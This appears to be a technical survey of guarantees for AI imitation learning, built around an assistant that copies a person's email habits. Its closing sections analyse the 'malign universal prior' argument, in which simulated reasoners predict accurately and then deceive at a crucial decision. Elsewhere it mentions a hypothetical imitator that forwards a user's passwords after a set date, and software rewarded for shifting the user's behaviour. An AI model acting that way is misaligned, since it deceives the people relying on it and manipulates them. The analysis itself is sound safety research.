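| The reward function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

The negative results hold even for threads of only two steps. Knowing the reward isn't enough because it identifies good situations but not the actions that lead to them. Knowing the value function isn't enough if the learner can't ask questions, because the learner doesn't try to follow Vera's path and so ends up in situations her record doesn't cover. In the worst case, the number of recordings it needs is proportional to the number of possible situations, even if there are only two candidate value functions.

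With 100 replies, a total score of at most 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, the positive result's bound on the number of questions is of order 10¹⁴, before logarithmic factors. A variant lowers this to about 10⁸. The guarantee is again about reward. In a synthetic test, OVI's score approached the expert's, but its total variation distance from the expert did not shrink.

### Trying things out without the human

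Espinosa-Dice and colleagues ask how much a learner can achieve with recordings of the expert and access to the environment. They begin with the ideal case of a learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to every action. For mail, this would mean knowing how every correspondent reacts to every possible reply.

Their tournament method uses this knowledge to compute how often each policy would visit each situation and take each action there. For every pair of policies, it constructs a test function that best distinguishes the two. It then chooses the policy whose averages on all of these tests come closest to the averages in the expert's record. The loss is at most

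3/(1 − γ) × (distance from the expert to the closest policy) + statistical error.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in how often the two policies take each action in each situation.

The bound is linear in the horizon for a fixed distance between the closest policy and the expert, but compounding errors can increase that distance. Suppose γ is 0.99, for an effective horizon of 100, and the closest policy makes a mistake once in 1,000 replies and never recovers. Its distance from the expert is then about 0.18. The bound on the loss is 55 points out of 100, and the actual loss could be about 9. Like the ρ-estimator, the method is also impractical for neural networks, because it compares every pair of policies.

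When the expert lies outside the learner's policy class, no method is efficient in general. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound from Jia and colleagues (2024) for a class that may contain up to 2^H policies. To come within 1/4 of the optimum, a learner must either consult the expert or experiment with the environment a number of times proportional to the size of the class. With H = 50, that could be about 10¹⁵ times. This holds even if the expert reveals the exact value of every action the learner asks about. The bound doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, because the error rate ε in that guarantee may be large.

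An efficient learner therefore needs additional structure, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose policy completeness. Their method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring rule from behavior. In each round, the algorithm updates the scoring rule to favor Vera over the imitator and improves the imitator under that rule. To avoid exploring every possible thread, it starts its search from situations in Vera's record.

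Policy completeness measures how much the class limits these improvements. Take any policy in the class and any scoring rule under consideration. Compute the average improvement available in Vera's situations if the learner could choose any action at all, then subtract the best improvement that some policy in the class can achieve. The largest such difference, over all policies and rules, is the completeness error ε_Π. With unlimited recordings, the imitator's shortfall is at most

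H · ε_Π + H² · (search error) + H · √(ln|R| / n),

where R is the set of scoring rules and n is the number of rounds. More computation shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

A class can satisfy this condition without containing the expert. Suppose Vera chooses between "Dear" and "Hello" in a way the software can't reproduce. This mismatch adds nothing to ε_Π if no rule in R depends on the greeting, but it does if some rule rewards her exact greeting. A larger R extends the guarantee to more kinds of harm but makes the condition harder to satisfy. R must also contain the true scoring rule, so the theorem moves the realizability assumption from policies to rewards. The first term isn't quadratic in H, but the total score is at most H, so the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1.

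Starting from Vera's situations can also mislead a misspecified learner. In one of the paper's examples, a humanoid robot learns to complete a backflip from the halfway point but can't reach that point on its own. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding starting points from other data helps if those data cover the situations that the best policy in the class would visit. This works well in a simulator, but an assistant dealing with real clients can't restart a conversation from the middle.

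### A demonstrator who makes slips

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* studies demonstrations from an expert who follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner's goal is to match the score of the good policy. Realizability requires this noise-free policy to be in the class.

When the learner has only recordings, the number of threads it needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2). If Vera slips on 10% of her replies and threads have 100 replies, this factor is about 46,000. It is this large because only about one thread in 38,000 contains no slips, and in nearly all the others, the later replies come from situations that a careful Vera might never have reached. Even a learner given the exact noise distribution can't avoid this growth in the worst case.

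If the learner can ask questions, it writes the replies itself, so Vera's slips don't carry over into later situations. She may still answer individual questions wrongly, but the learner can correct for this statistically. The number of rounds then grows with H²/(1 − η)², where η is the noise rate. At 10% noise, the factor 1/(1 − η)² increases the number of rounds by only about 23%. When the clean expert is deterministic, the learner doesn't need to know the noise, as long as it is not too large or too concentrated on one action.

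All of this depends on knowing what counts as a slip. If Vera refuses one file request in ten because something about it bothers her, a learner that treats those refusals as noise will remove them and become less cautious than she is.

### Knowing when to stop

Cohen and colleagues' conservative imitator asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. *Learning When to Stop* applies a similar idea to an imitator that moves to a new environment. The imitator learns from complete recordings in the old environment and from partial recordings in the new one, which show the situations an expert reached but not the expert's actions. For example, a developer might have full sensor data from cars in one city but only dashcam footage from another.

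The learner picks a base policy and a small set of other policies, called validators, that all fit the old recordings. It follows the base policy until a validator disagrees, and then it stops. It should rarely stop in the old environment, and in the new one it should do little worse than the expert until it stops.

A symmetry argument shows that a few validators are enough. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over policies, the challenger is the first to disagree with the base policy with probability at most 1/(K + 1). A standard result from game theory then gives a way to choose validators that works about as well against every policy that fits the data. Under realizability, the expert's policy is one of these policies, so the imitator usually stops before it departs from what the expert would do.

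Without realizability, the expert may not be among the policies that the validators guard against. The paper therefore allows validators that fit the old recordings imperfectly and penalizes their errors by an amount Λ. Let Δ be the misspecification, measured as before by how often the best policy departs from the expert at any point in an episode. With unlimited data, the average stopping rate in the old environment and the average excess cost in the new one (as a share of the maximum) satisfy

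stopping rate ≤ (K + 1)Δ + 1/Λ, and excess cost ≤ Δ + ΛΔ + 1/K.

More validators catch more departures but also cause more false alarms. With Δ = 0.0001 and K = Λ = 100, both bounds are about 0.02. In general, the bounds scale with the square root of Δ, so even slight misspecification has a disproportionate effect. The result covers only deterministic experts and policies.

Validators can't detect a mistake they all share, such as confirming the fraudulent bank account in the earlier example. The theorem still holds, because those letters are rare and Δ already accounts for them.

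The misspecified bound also counts only costs incurred before the imitator stops. The paper does analyze an imitator that hands control back to the expert, and there it counts costs over the whole episode, including any trouble the expert inherits, but that analysis assumes realizability. The bound therefore doesn't cover the case where a misspecified assistant commits Vera to a bad agreement, then stops and leaves her to get out of it.

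## Theorems on demonstrators who change or respond to the imitator

Most of the guarantees so far compare the imitator with a Vera whose habits stay the same. But people's habits change as they get promoted, grow tired of certain clients and learn to rely on their software. How much change a theorem allows depends on what it assumes stays fixed.

### Fixed with respect to what?

Stationarity can mean that threads are independent and identically distributed. It can also mean that Vera's probabilities depend only on the current letter or, more weakly, that they are a fixed function of everything that has happened so far.

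| | Threads independent and alike | Policy fixed given the current letter | Policy fixed given the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera treats all letters alike, and clients forget old threads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vera treats all letters alike, but clients remember old threads | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vera declines everything after her fifth acceptance of the month | No | No | Yes |
| Vera gets a promotion that the mail never mentions | No | No | Only with the date built into the policy |

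The horizon-free bound for behavior cloning requires independent threads, but the conservative imitator of Cohen and colleagues requires only that the demonstrator's policy be fixed given the whole history. This is a weak requirement because a complete history never occurs twice, so almost any series of changes can be written as a fixed function of it. For example, a policy that accepts 90% of the first 5,000 invitations and 10% of the rest meets the requirement. The main restriction is realizability, which means that the policy must be on the imitator's list with a positive prior weight.

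### Fairness

The comparison with what would have happened if Vera had handled everything also requires the fairness condition mentioned earlier: neither her choices nor her correspondents' responses may depend on whether she or the imitator chose an action. Ordinary office life breaks this condition easily:

- A client answers more coldly when a letter carries a note that software wrote it.
- A bank carries out Vera's instructions but telephones to confirm identical ones from her assistant.
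- Vera only skims the threads that the assistant has handled, so she overlooks a promise it made.
- After 30 questions in one morning, she answers the next with whatever will end the interruption.

Hidden information can make fairness fail even if nobody knows or cares who wrote a letter. In the diary example, Vera's diary determines all her answers for the week. If she has already sent an acceptance this week, her next reply will certainly be an acceptance too. If the software sent it, she will accept only half the time. Her probabilities therefore depend on who sent the first reply, even though she consults only her diary.

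Several of the imitator's guarantees don't need fairness. The questions still taper off, the true policy still probably stays in the top set, and the imitator's probabilities still approach Vera's. But these results describe Vera's behaviour when the assistant is present. Fairness is necessary for the theorem on rare events and for the result that the KL divergence between the two courses of events grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3) over t steps. Cohen and colleagues reply that if the world treats identical actions differently depending on who chose them, it is unclear what imitation accomplishes. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but many people want software to identify itself, and that alone can violate the fairness condition.

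### Changes from outside

Suppose Vera's habits change a few times for reasons unrelated to the software. A learner can prepare for this by treating a sequence of policies as a single hypothesis, such as "policy 12 up to reply 40,000, then policy 305". Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proved a bound for this approach in 1998, and Koolen and de Rooij (2013) proved a version of it for log loss in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*.

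The cost follows from counting the sequences. Let there be N policies, T replies and k switches.

1. The switches can fall in any k of the T − 1 gaps between replies, which gives C(T − 1, k) possible sets of dates, where C counts combinations.
2. There are N choices for the first policy and N − 1 for each later one, or N(N − 1)ᵏ in total.
3. If every sequence has equal prior weight, the total error is at most the logarithm of the number of sequences:

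ln C(T − 1, k) + ln N + k · ln(N − 1).

With N = 1,000, k = 5 and T = 1,000,000, the dates contribute 64.3 nats and the policies 41.4, for a total of about 106 nats. If Vera never changed, the total would be 6.9 nats, so each switch adds about 20. Averaged over the million replies, the total is about 0.0001 nats per reply. If no sequence matches her exactly, the total also includes the mismatch of the best one, as in the general misspecified bound.

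No computer could keep a separate weight for each of these roughly 10⁴⁶ sequences. Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm, Fixed Share, keeps only one weight per policy. After each Bayesian update, it takes a small share s of every weight and spreads the total evenly over all the policies. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes this as exponential weighting over all the sequences with a special prior. If s equals the true switching frequency, here 0.000005, the bound is 107.5 nats, only slightly worse than the bound from counting the sequences.

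The share matters because ordinary Bayesian learning can leave almost no weight on a policy that the demonstrator later adopts. Suppose Vera accepts 90% of 1,000 invitations and then, in her new job, accepts 10%. An ordinary learner needs about another 1,000 invitations to give the 10% policy as much weight as the 90% policy. Under Fixed Share, no weight falls below s/N, or 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the 10% policy catches up after about 11 invitations.

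The learner must guess s in advance, and it is much better to guess too low than too high. If s is 0.001, as though Vera changed once every thousand replies, the bound rises to about 1,080 nats and keeps growing in proportion to time. If s is one in a billion, the bound is about 145 nats. Koolen and de Rooij also describe versions that learn the rate from the data or lower it over time.

The above applies to a learner that predicts with a mixture and sees every reply. Switching weakens the guarantee far more for the conservative imitator. The true sequence has a prior weight w of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and α must be smaller still, so the query bound, which grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w, exceeds 10¹⁸⁰.

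A sharper proof would not remove the difficulty. For each of the other 999 policies, there is a sequence that matches the true one up to now and then switches to that policy. These sequences fit Vera's record as well as the true one does, so an α small enough to keep the true sequence in the top set keeps them there too. The imitator therefore asks Vera whenever any of the 1,000 policies disagree, for as long as another switch remains possible. A larger α would end the questions, but the imitator learns only from Vera's answers, so it would then miss a real change. If she can change at any moment and the mail shows no sign of it, no imitator can stop asking and still be sure of imitating her correctly.

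### Steady drift

Fixed Share suits abrupt changes. If Vera instead becomes slightly less sociable every week, there is no single date on which to switch, and the usual remedy is to give data less weight as it ages.

Suppose her acceptance rate is near 50% and falls by 0.0001 with every invitation. The learner predicts the next reply from her average over the last W invitations. These invitations are on average about W/2 steps old, so the estimate has an upward bias of about 0.0001 × W/2. It also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/W).

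| Window W | Bias | Chance variation | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 370 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.101 |

A window of about 370 is best, and even then the error stays near 0.03 for as long as the drift continues. More data can't help, because the older data are out of date by the time the new data arrive. Drift that is eight times slower only halves the error.

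The learner can do better if it knows something about the drift. A hypothesis with this exact rate of decline built in would have no lag. Koolen and de Rooij describe a less demanding option, in which most switches are to neighboring policies, such as from 50% to 49%.

Forgetting also erases lessons that come up rarely. Vera always telephones first when a letter is about a changed bank account, but only one in 6,900 of her letters is. If the learner kept only the last 370 letters of all kinds, it would have no example of her rule about 95% of the time. It might need to forget her views on invitations while remembering her precautions against fraud, which it can't do with a single window for all letters.

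### When the imitator causes the change

In the examples above, Vera would have changed even without the imitator. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) instead studies predictions that influence what they predict. If a bank's model rates a borrower as a high default risk, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The paper represents this influence as a map from each possible model to the distribution of data that would arise if that model were in use. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model.

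Here is a simple loop of this kind. When Vera works alone, she gives clients an average discount of 1%. When the software also answers mail, her discount is

1 + 0.5 × the software's discount.

The developer first trains the software on Vera's old mail, so it gives 1%. Vera then moves to 1.5%. After retraining, the software gives 1.5% and she moves to 1.75%. Her next values are 1.875% and 1.9375%, and the sequence approaches 2%, which is stable because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Each retraining halves the remaining distance, so after ten the software is within 0.001 percentage points of the stable point.

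Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point whenever

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The loss function curves upward at a rate of at least γ (strong convexity), and its slope changes at a rate of at most β (smoothness). Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which the discount example meets with ε = 0.5. If Vera instead added 1.1 times the software's discount, the software's discount would reach 18.5% after ten retrainings and keep rising.

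Retraining can also cycle instead of converging. Suppose Vera tries to balance the software by accepting every invitation if the software accepts fewer than half, and declining every invitation otherwise. Each retraining then switches the software between accepting every invitation and declining every invitation, and no stable point exists. Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any one of their conditions on the loss or the sensitivity is missing.

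A model can be stable without having the lowest error. In an example adapted from theirs, the software predicts that Vera will accept an invitation with probability 0.5 + d, and seeing this prediction makes her accept with probability 0.7 + 0.2d. The stable point is d = 0.25, where the prediction and her true rate are both 75%. But the expected squared error is lower at d = 1/3, where the software predicts 83% and she accepts 77% of the time, because the exaggerated prediction makes her more predictable. A developer who tuned the software for the lowest error in use, rather than retraining it on each new batch of data, would reward it for changing her behavior.

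The mathematics assumes that the same model always produces the same response, no matter when it is used. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the response depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal parameters, which is more natural for Vera because she sees letters, not network weights. But people's responses can also change as they get used to a model. If someone switched the software off, the formula predicts that Vera would return to 1% at once, even though she might have forgotten why she used to be so firm.

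### Which Vera?

At the stable point of the discount example, Vera and the software both give 2%, so the usual test of comparing their letters would find no difference. The imitator's harm is still at most Vera's harm plus the distance between them, but this Vera has doubled her discounts because of the software. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a related problem, in which predictors shape the data while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. No efficient test comparing predictions with outcomes would then reveal the influence.

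Whether fairness holds here depends on which letters Vera responds to. If she responds to whatever letters last went out in her name, no matter who wrote them, she would also drift to 2% without the software, by responding to her own letters. The software has done nothing that she wouldn't have done, so fairness holds. If she responds only to the software's letters, she would have stayed at 1% without it. Fairness then fails, and no theorem about what happens under Vera alone covers the rise from 1% to 2%.

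A developer could train on the old mail only and never retrain. The software would stay at 1%, matching Vera's earlier behavior, while she moved to 1.5%. For a safety argument, her earlier behavior is usually the better reference, because her record is the reason for trusting a copy of her. But if she raised her discounts because she saw that they brought clients back, the frozen copy would preserve a mistake. The developer could estimate how much of the change is due to the software by keeping it away from some of her clients and hiding its other letters from her, although this would use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

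### A predictor in the world it predicts

A hypothesis can account for how Vera responds to letters already sent, because those letters are part of the history. Someone who models the software itself poses a more fundamental problem.

Suppose a rival firm gets a copy of the program that Vera's assistant uses to predict the firm's next move. The firm has two possible moves and always makes the one the copy gives the lower probability, or the first if they are tied. The predicted probability of the actual move is therefore never above one half, and each prediction adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the total error. Now suppose the assistant predicts with a Bayesian mixture that includes the firm's behavior as a hypothesis with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The dominance bound then limits the total error to 69.3 nats, but the error would pass this limit at the 101st move. This is a contradiction, so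 the firm's behavior can't be in the mixture's hypothesis class, whatever else the class contains.

Even the class of all computable hypotheses generally excludes a world that depends on the predictions of the universal mixture over that class, because the mixture isn't computable. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, explain why the mixture can't predict itself. It has to produce an answer even if one of its hypotheses loops forever, so it needs an oracle that detects endless loops, but its hypotheses are ordinary programs without one. Its guarantee holds in every computable world but not in a world that depends on its predictions, which is the situation of any predictor that people consult before they act.

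Game theorists know a version of this as the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives positive prior probability to how the others actually play. But a player's best strategy depends on beliefs about the others' strategies, which depend on their beliefs about the player. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class. The class must be large because one containing only a single equilibrium strategy for each player would include the best responses but leave the players nothing to learn. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that progress was slow and that several impossibility results followed.

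One way to avoid this problem is to use a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

That last provision resolves the paradox of the contrary firm. The firm asks the oracle whether its own probability of making the first move is greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer is false, because a yes leads the firm to make the second move and a no leads it to make the first. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the firm makes each move with probability exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong. A predictor that gives each move probability one half then has no KL error,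 because the firm's choice is truly random.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used these oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their class consists of all environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute, and it contains the Bayesian agents defined over it. Because those agents may still play badly in an unknown environment, the convergence result uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Such agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

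Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, judge that the earlier paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players. They solve it for known repeated games and give more complete proofs of many of the earlier paper's other results. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer, but it can never determine how close they are.

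For imitation, these results restore the first step of the Bayesian proof. Vera can have positive prior weight even if she and the assistant reason about each other, provided that a program with the oracle could reproduce her. But the convergence theorems show that the players converge to an equilibrium, which can be a bad one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Similarly, Vera and her assistant could come to predict each other perfectly while both behave worse than she would have alone.

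### Agents that predict themselves

In most of this theory, the agent predicts the world and treats its own actions as free choices. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study embedded Bayesian agents, which also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent and how it learns. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even when the future is unlike the past. The result therefore requires no stationarity assumption beyond realizability. When the hypothesis class includes all computable universes, they again use reflective oracles to ensure that it also contains the agents.

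Self-prediction changes how the agents behave, because an agent's own choice can be evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. A conventional agent defects, since its choice has no effect on the other copy. An embedded agent can learn that the copies tend to act alike, so it expects the other copy to cooperate if it does. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to itself.

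Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the remedy for self-delusion in the diary example if the agent has the right hypothesis about what produces its actions. In that example, the learner had to stop treating its own acceptance as evidence that Vera's week was clear. An embedded agent that knows its own program wrote its acceptance without access to the diary has no reason to infer anything about the week from the acceptance.

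A model trained only on Vera's old mail also predicts both sides of the correspondence, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest their theory as an idealized picture of agents built on such models. But this model is in a worse position because Vera wrote every reply in its training data. Those data fit equally well with the hypothesis that she is still writing and the hypothesis that the software has taken over. Once the software sends its first letter, however, the two hypotheses imply different things about what an acceptance reveals.

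## Arguments that the broadest priors contain hypotheses with goals

Many of the failures so far happened because the learner's list lacked the right hypothesis. No hypothesis on it included the telephone rule, for example, or Vera's promotion. The most ambitious remedy is Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives positive weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Some critics doubt that this prior is as universal as its name suggests. Others argue that such a long list includes programs that simulate beings with their own goals, who could use the learner's predictions to influence the people relying on them.

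### Every program at once

Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and give it a program written by flipping a coin for each bit. The universal prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. A given 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024 and a given 20-bit program with a probability of about one in a million, so short programs count for far more than long ones. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so one that takes a trillion years counts as much as one with the same number of bits that finishes in a second.

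According to the mixture bound in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the prior's extra log loss compared with any rival predictor is less than the length in bits of a program that makes the universal computer behave like the rival.

These lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. If one computer needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run another's programs, switching to it lengthens each program by at most 1,000 bits, and the bound on total error grows by at most the same amount. That constant matters little in the long run, but it may be larger than the total loss on all the mail Vera will ever write. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that on a computer whose shortest program is longer than m bits, the usual bound no longer guarantees fewer than m errors.

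The choice of computer matters much more when the learner acts. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts with a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic" prior around an arbitrary rule of conduct, such as accepting every invitation. In one hypothesis, the world behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but after the first violation the agent gets zero reward forever. Suppose this hypothesis has 100 times the weight of all the others combined. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent then expects a reward of at most 1/101 from breaking the rule, so it obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Because it never breaks the rule, it never sees evidence against the hypothesis, which therefore never loses weight. The prior is still universal because it gives every computable world some weight.

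Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, revives a more basic doubt from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, a program can run a copy of it and always do whatever the predictor assigns a lower probability. The predictor never learns this pattern, although a computer generates it, so no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The universal prior can do so only because no computer can calculate it.

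Developers could approximate the prior by limiting the length and running time of the programs, but the approximation would be computable, so it would fail to predict some computable sequence. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth, who argues that this creates a dilemma. Defenders of the prior say that the choice of computer stops mattering with enough data and that approximations solve the problem of computability, but they can't rely on both replies because two approximations may never come to agree.

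Sterkenburg also questions whether a preference for short programs explains why the prior predicts well. The proof that it predicts well requires only that every hypothesis have positive weight. But the argument that follows depends entirely on which programs are shorter.

### A universe inside a hypothesis

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a blog post that the universal prior is "malign". Mark Xu set out the argument more fully in 2020. It applies when people use the prior for a prediction that affects an important decision. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of users who want a predictor to tell them now what a person who will think for a year in a sealed room will eventually write.

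The argument has five premises:

1. Short programs can contain whole universes. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, take only a few bytes in some programming languages, and the prior charges nothing for running time.
2. Some of these universes contain reasoners. Given enough space and time, something like evolution may produce beings that plan, and these beings may come to control much of their universe.
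3. Some of the reasoners want to influence whoever uses the prior. They discover that a short program describes their universe, so its output carries weight in the prior. If they care about what happens in other universes, this gives them a way to affect decisions there.
4. They are able to do it. A hypothesis consists of a universe and a rule for reading data from it, such as "record this cell every million steps". The reasoners take control of cells that a short rule would read. They make those cells reproduce someone's data accurately until an important decision, and then change the output to suit themselves.
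5. The resulting hypotheses have at least roughly as much weight as the honest one.

If all five are true, the learner assigns much of its probability at the crucial moment to whatever the reasoners want it to predict. The discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* includes a story from the reasoners' side. A civilization spreads through its universe over a very long time and finds that a Turing machine with only 22 states may describe all of its physics. Its members come to believe they live inside the imagination of someone who is thinking about the universal prior.

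In Christiano's argument, the program contains only some laws of physics and a reading rule. The reasoners decide for themselves when to deceive, so the program doesn't have to specify a date. This weakens the objection that a hypothesis which predicts well and then turns bad must be more complicated than one that simply predicts well. The objection does hold for the program described earlier, which answers as Vera would until a set date and then forwards her passwords. Picking out one reply in a million takes about 20 bits, so the date alone makes that program about a million times less probable than the true one.

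### Counting the bits

The last premise compares two program lengths. The honest hypothesis is a program of P + D bits that simulates our universe and reads Vera's mail from it. P bits specify the universe's laws and starting state, and D bits pick out the mail, one archive on one planet, from everything else the program could record.

The malign hypothesis needs P′ bits for the reasoners' universe and C bits for a reading rule whose output they control. The reasoners control a limited number of such outputs and have to divide them among all the data they might imitate. If they divided them according to the universal prior, Vera's mail would get a share of about 2^−(P + D), and the malign hypothesis would be P′ + C bits longer than the honest one.

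But the reasoners have no interest in imitating a thermometer in a cloud of interstellar dust. They can concentrate on data that someone will use, with this particular prior, to make an important decision. Suppose such data make up a fraction f of the prior's total weight and Vera's mail is among them. Its share is then 1/f times larger, which saves A = log₂(1/f) bits. *Some problems with making induction benign* calls this the anthropic update, and notes that the universal prior cannot make it on its own. The two lengths are now

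honest: P + D

malign: P + D + P′ + C − A.

The malign hypothesis is shorter if A is greater than P′ + C. If f is one in a quadrillion, A is about 50 bits. The malign hypothesis then has about 1,000 times the weight of the honest one if P′ + C is 40 bits, and the honest one has about 1,000 times the weight of the malign one if P′ + C is 60 bits. The two cases differ by 20 bits, which is less than it takes to store three letters of ordinary text, and nobody knows any of these quantities nearly that precisely.

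Xu roughly estimates that specifying a version of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to life and a reading rule takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He guesses that the reasoners would care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and about one decision in a thousand. These guesses imply an A of 30 to 40 bits, so by this accounting the honest hypothesis wins easily.

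Xu nevertheless expects the malign hypotheses to have considerable influence. He supposes that the learner has already seen data that take at least a megabyte to describe, and a description that long could easily include a more elaborate universe whose inhabitants care about this decision in particular. But the malign hypothesis has to describe the same data, so each bit added to make the universe more elaborate helps only if it saves more than one bit elsewhere.

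A better reply from defenders is that A could be far larger than these guesses. Nearly all of the prior's weight may belong to programs in which nobody lives, let alone makes decisions. The honest hypothesis must also specify a universe that supports life, so much of P′ may cancel.

The honest program could also include the anthropic update, by specifying that its data come from among the data that matter to users of this prior. If this takes B bits, the honest program's length becomes P + D − A + B, which is shorter than the malign length whenever B is less than P′ + C. A programmer would find it hard to define "matters to users of this prior" in a few dozen bits. A Game of Life universe might get the same result from a few simple rules, by producing beings who understand the phrase. But those beings also have to guess which outputs a short rule would read, and wrong guesses waste some of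 their influence. Participants in the discussion of Christiano's argument agreed that the outcome depends on these constants, but did not agree on which hypothesis would be shorter. Even if the lengths were equal, the problem would be serious, because the malign hypothesis would have half of the combined weight.

### An honest oracle

David Matolcsi thinks the argument depends little on the universal prior. His *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* starts with a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether to accept a neighboring alien civilization's territorial demands or go to war.

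Suppose someone elsewhere runs many simulations of this moment and arranges for every war in them to end in disaster. If the oracle assigns a high probability to being inside one of these simulations, its best prediction is that war would be a disaster, so humanity gives in. This version of the argument requires only a predictor that tries to explain its own observations and gives real weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation. It does not depend on short programs or infinite computing power.

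But the oracle may not be mistaken if there is good reason to think it is in a simulation. Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument on these grounds. He thought the universal prior was the proper way to weigh the evidence, so people should take any threat from simulators as seriously as the prior implied. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why he now finds the argument more plausible.

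His reason concerns D, the number of bits needed to locate the data. People know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, probably a computer attached to some sensors. The universal prior doesn't include this knowledge, so it gives a low probability to data from a robot's camera, among all the places a program could look. The simulators' hypothesis avoids much of this penalty, because simulators would naturally choose to copy a decision-maker's point of view. On this account, the malign hypothesis gains weight from a mistake in the prior that a sensible person wouldn't make.

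One possible repair is to tell the learner that it is a physical program somewhere in the world. *Some problems with making induction benign* argues that this would allow a different attack. Alien civilizations could build many copies of the program and give them the same data followed by a message of the aliens' choosing. Most copies that had seen those data would then receive the aliens' message next. The copies wouldn't have to be simulated, because a civilization with galaxies to spare could keep them on real planets used as "zoos".

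The learner could give more weight to copies whose decisions affect more of the universe, since a zoo planet affects very little. But someone would have to write a formula in advance that specifies which parts of the universe matter, and the aliens could exploit any error in it. For example, they could give their zoos control of a region that the formula wrongly counts as valuable.

### Bounded errors and a single decision

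The mixture bound is the best general reason for confidence. If the world is computable and doesn't depend on the learner's own predictions, a malign hypothesis can't keep making bad predictions without losing its weight to the true one. In the long run, no computable predictor does better than the universal prior, so the reasoners can't have lasting influence.

However, the bound does not restrict when the errors happen. Suppose a 1,000-bit program describes Vera exactly. Each time the mixture gives only 1% to a reply she was certain to send, it loses about 6.6 bits, so the bound allows this about 150 times. Reasoners who had predicted her mail perfectly for years could deliberately make a single error on the letter that transfers her savings. The hypothesis would lose its weight only after the transfer.

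The objection is much stronger for decisions that provide feedback and allow recovery. If the software makes 150 mistaken suggestions about lunch, Vera can correct them all. The objection is weak for irreversible decisions and for questions whose correct answers nobody ever learns.

Wyeth offers a more specific reason to expect the influence to fade. The moments when simulators would interfere should be easy to describe, since a long description would reduce the hypothesis's prior weight. At most about 2ᵏ⁺¹ moments have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so easily described moments become rarer over time. A learner that passes many of them without interference should gradually conclude that it isn't in that kind of simulation. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years, because even late moments can have short descriptions, and that the possibility of interference could still affect important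 decisions in the meantime.

### Whether the reasoners could, and whether they would

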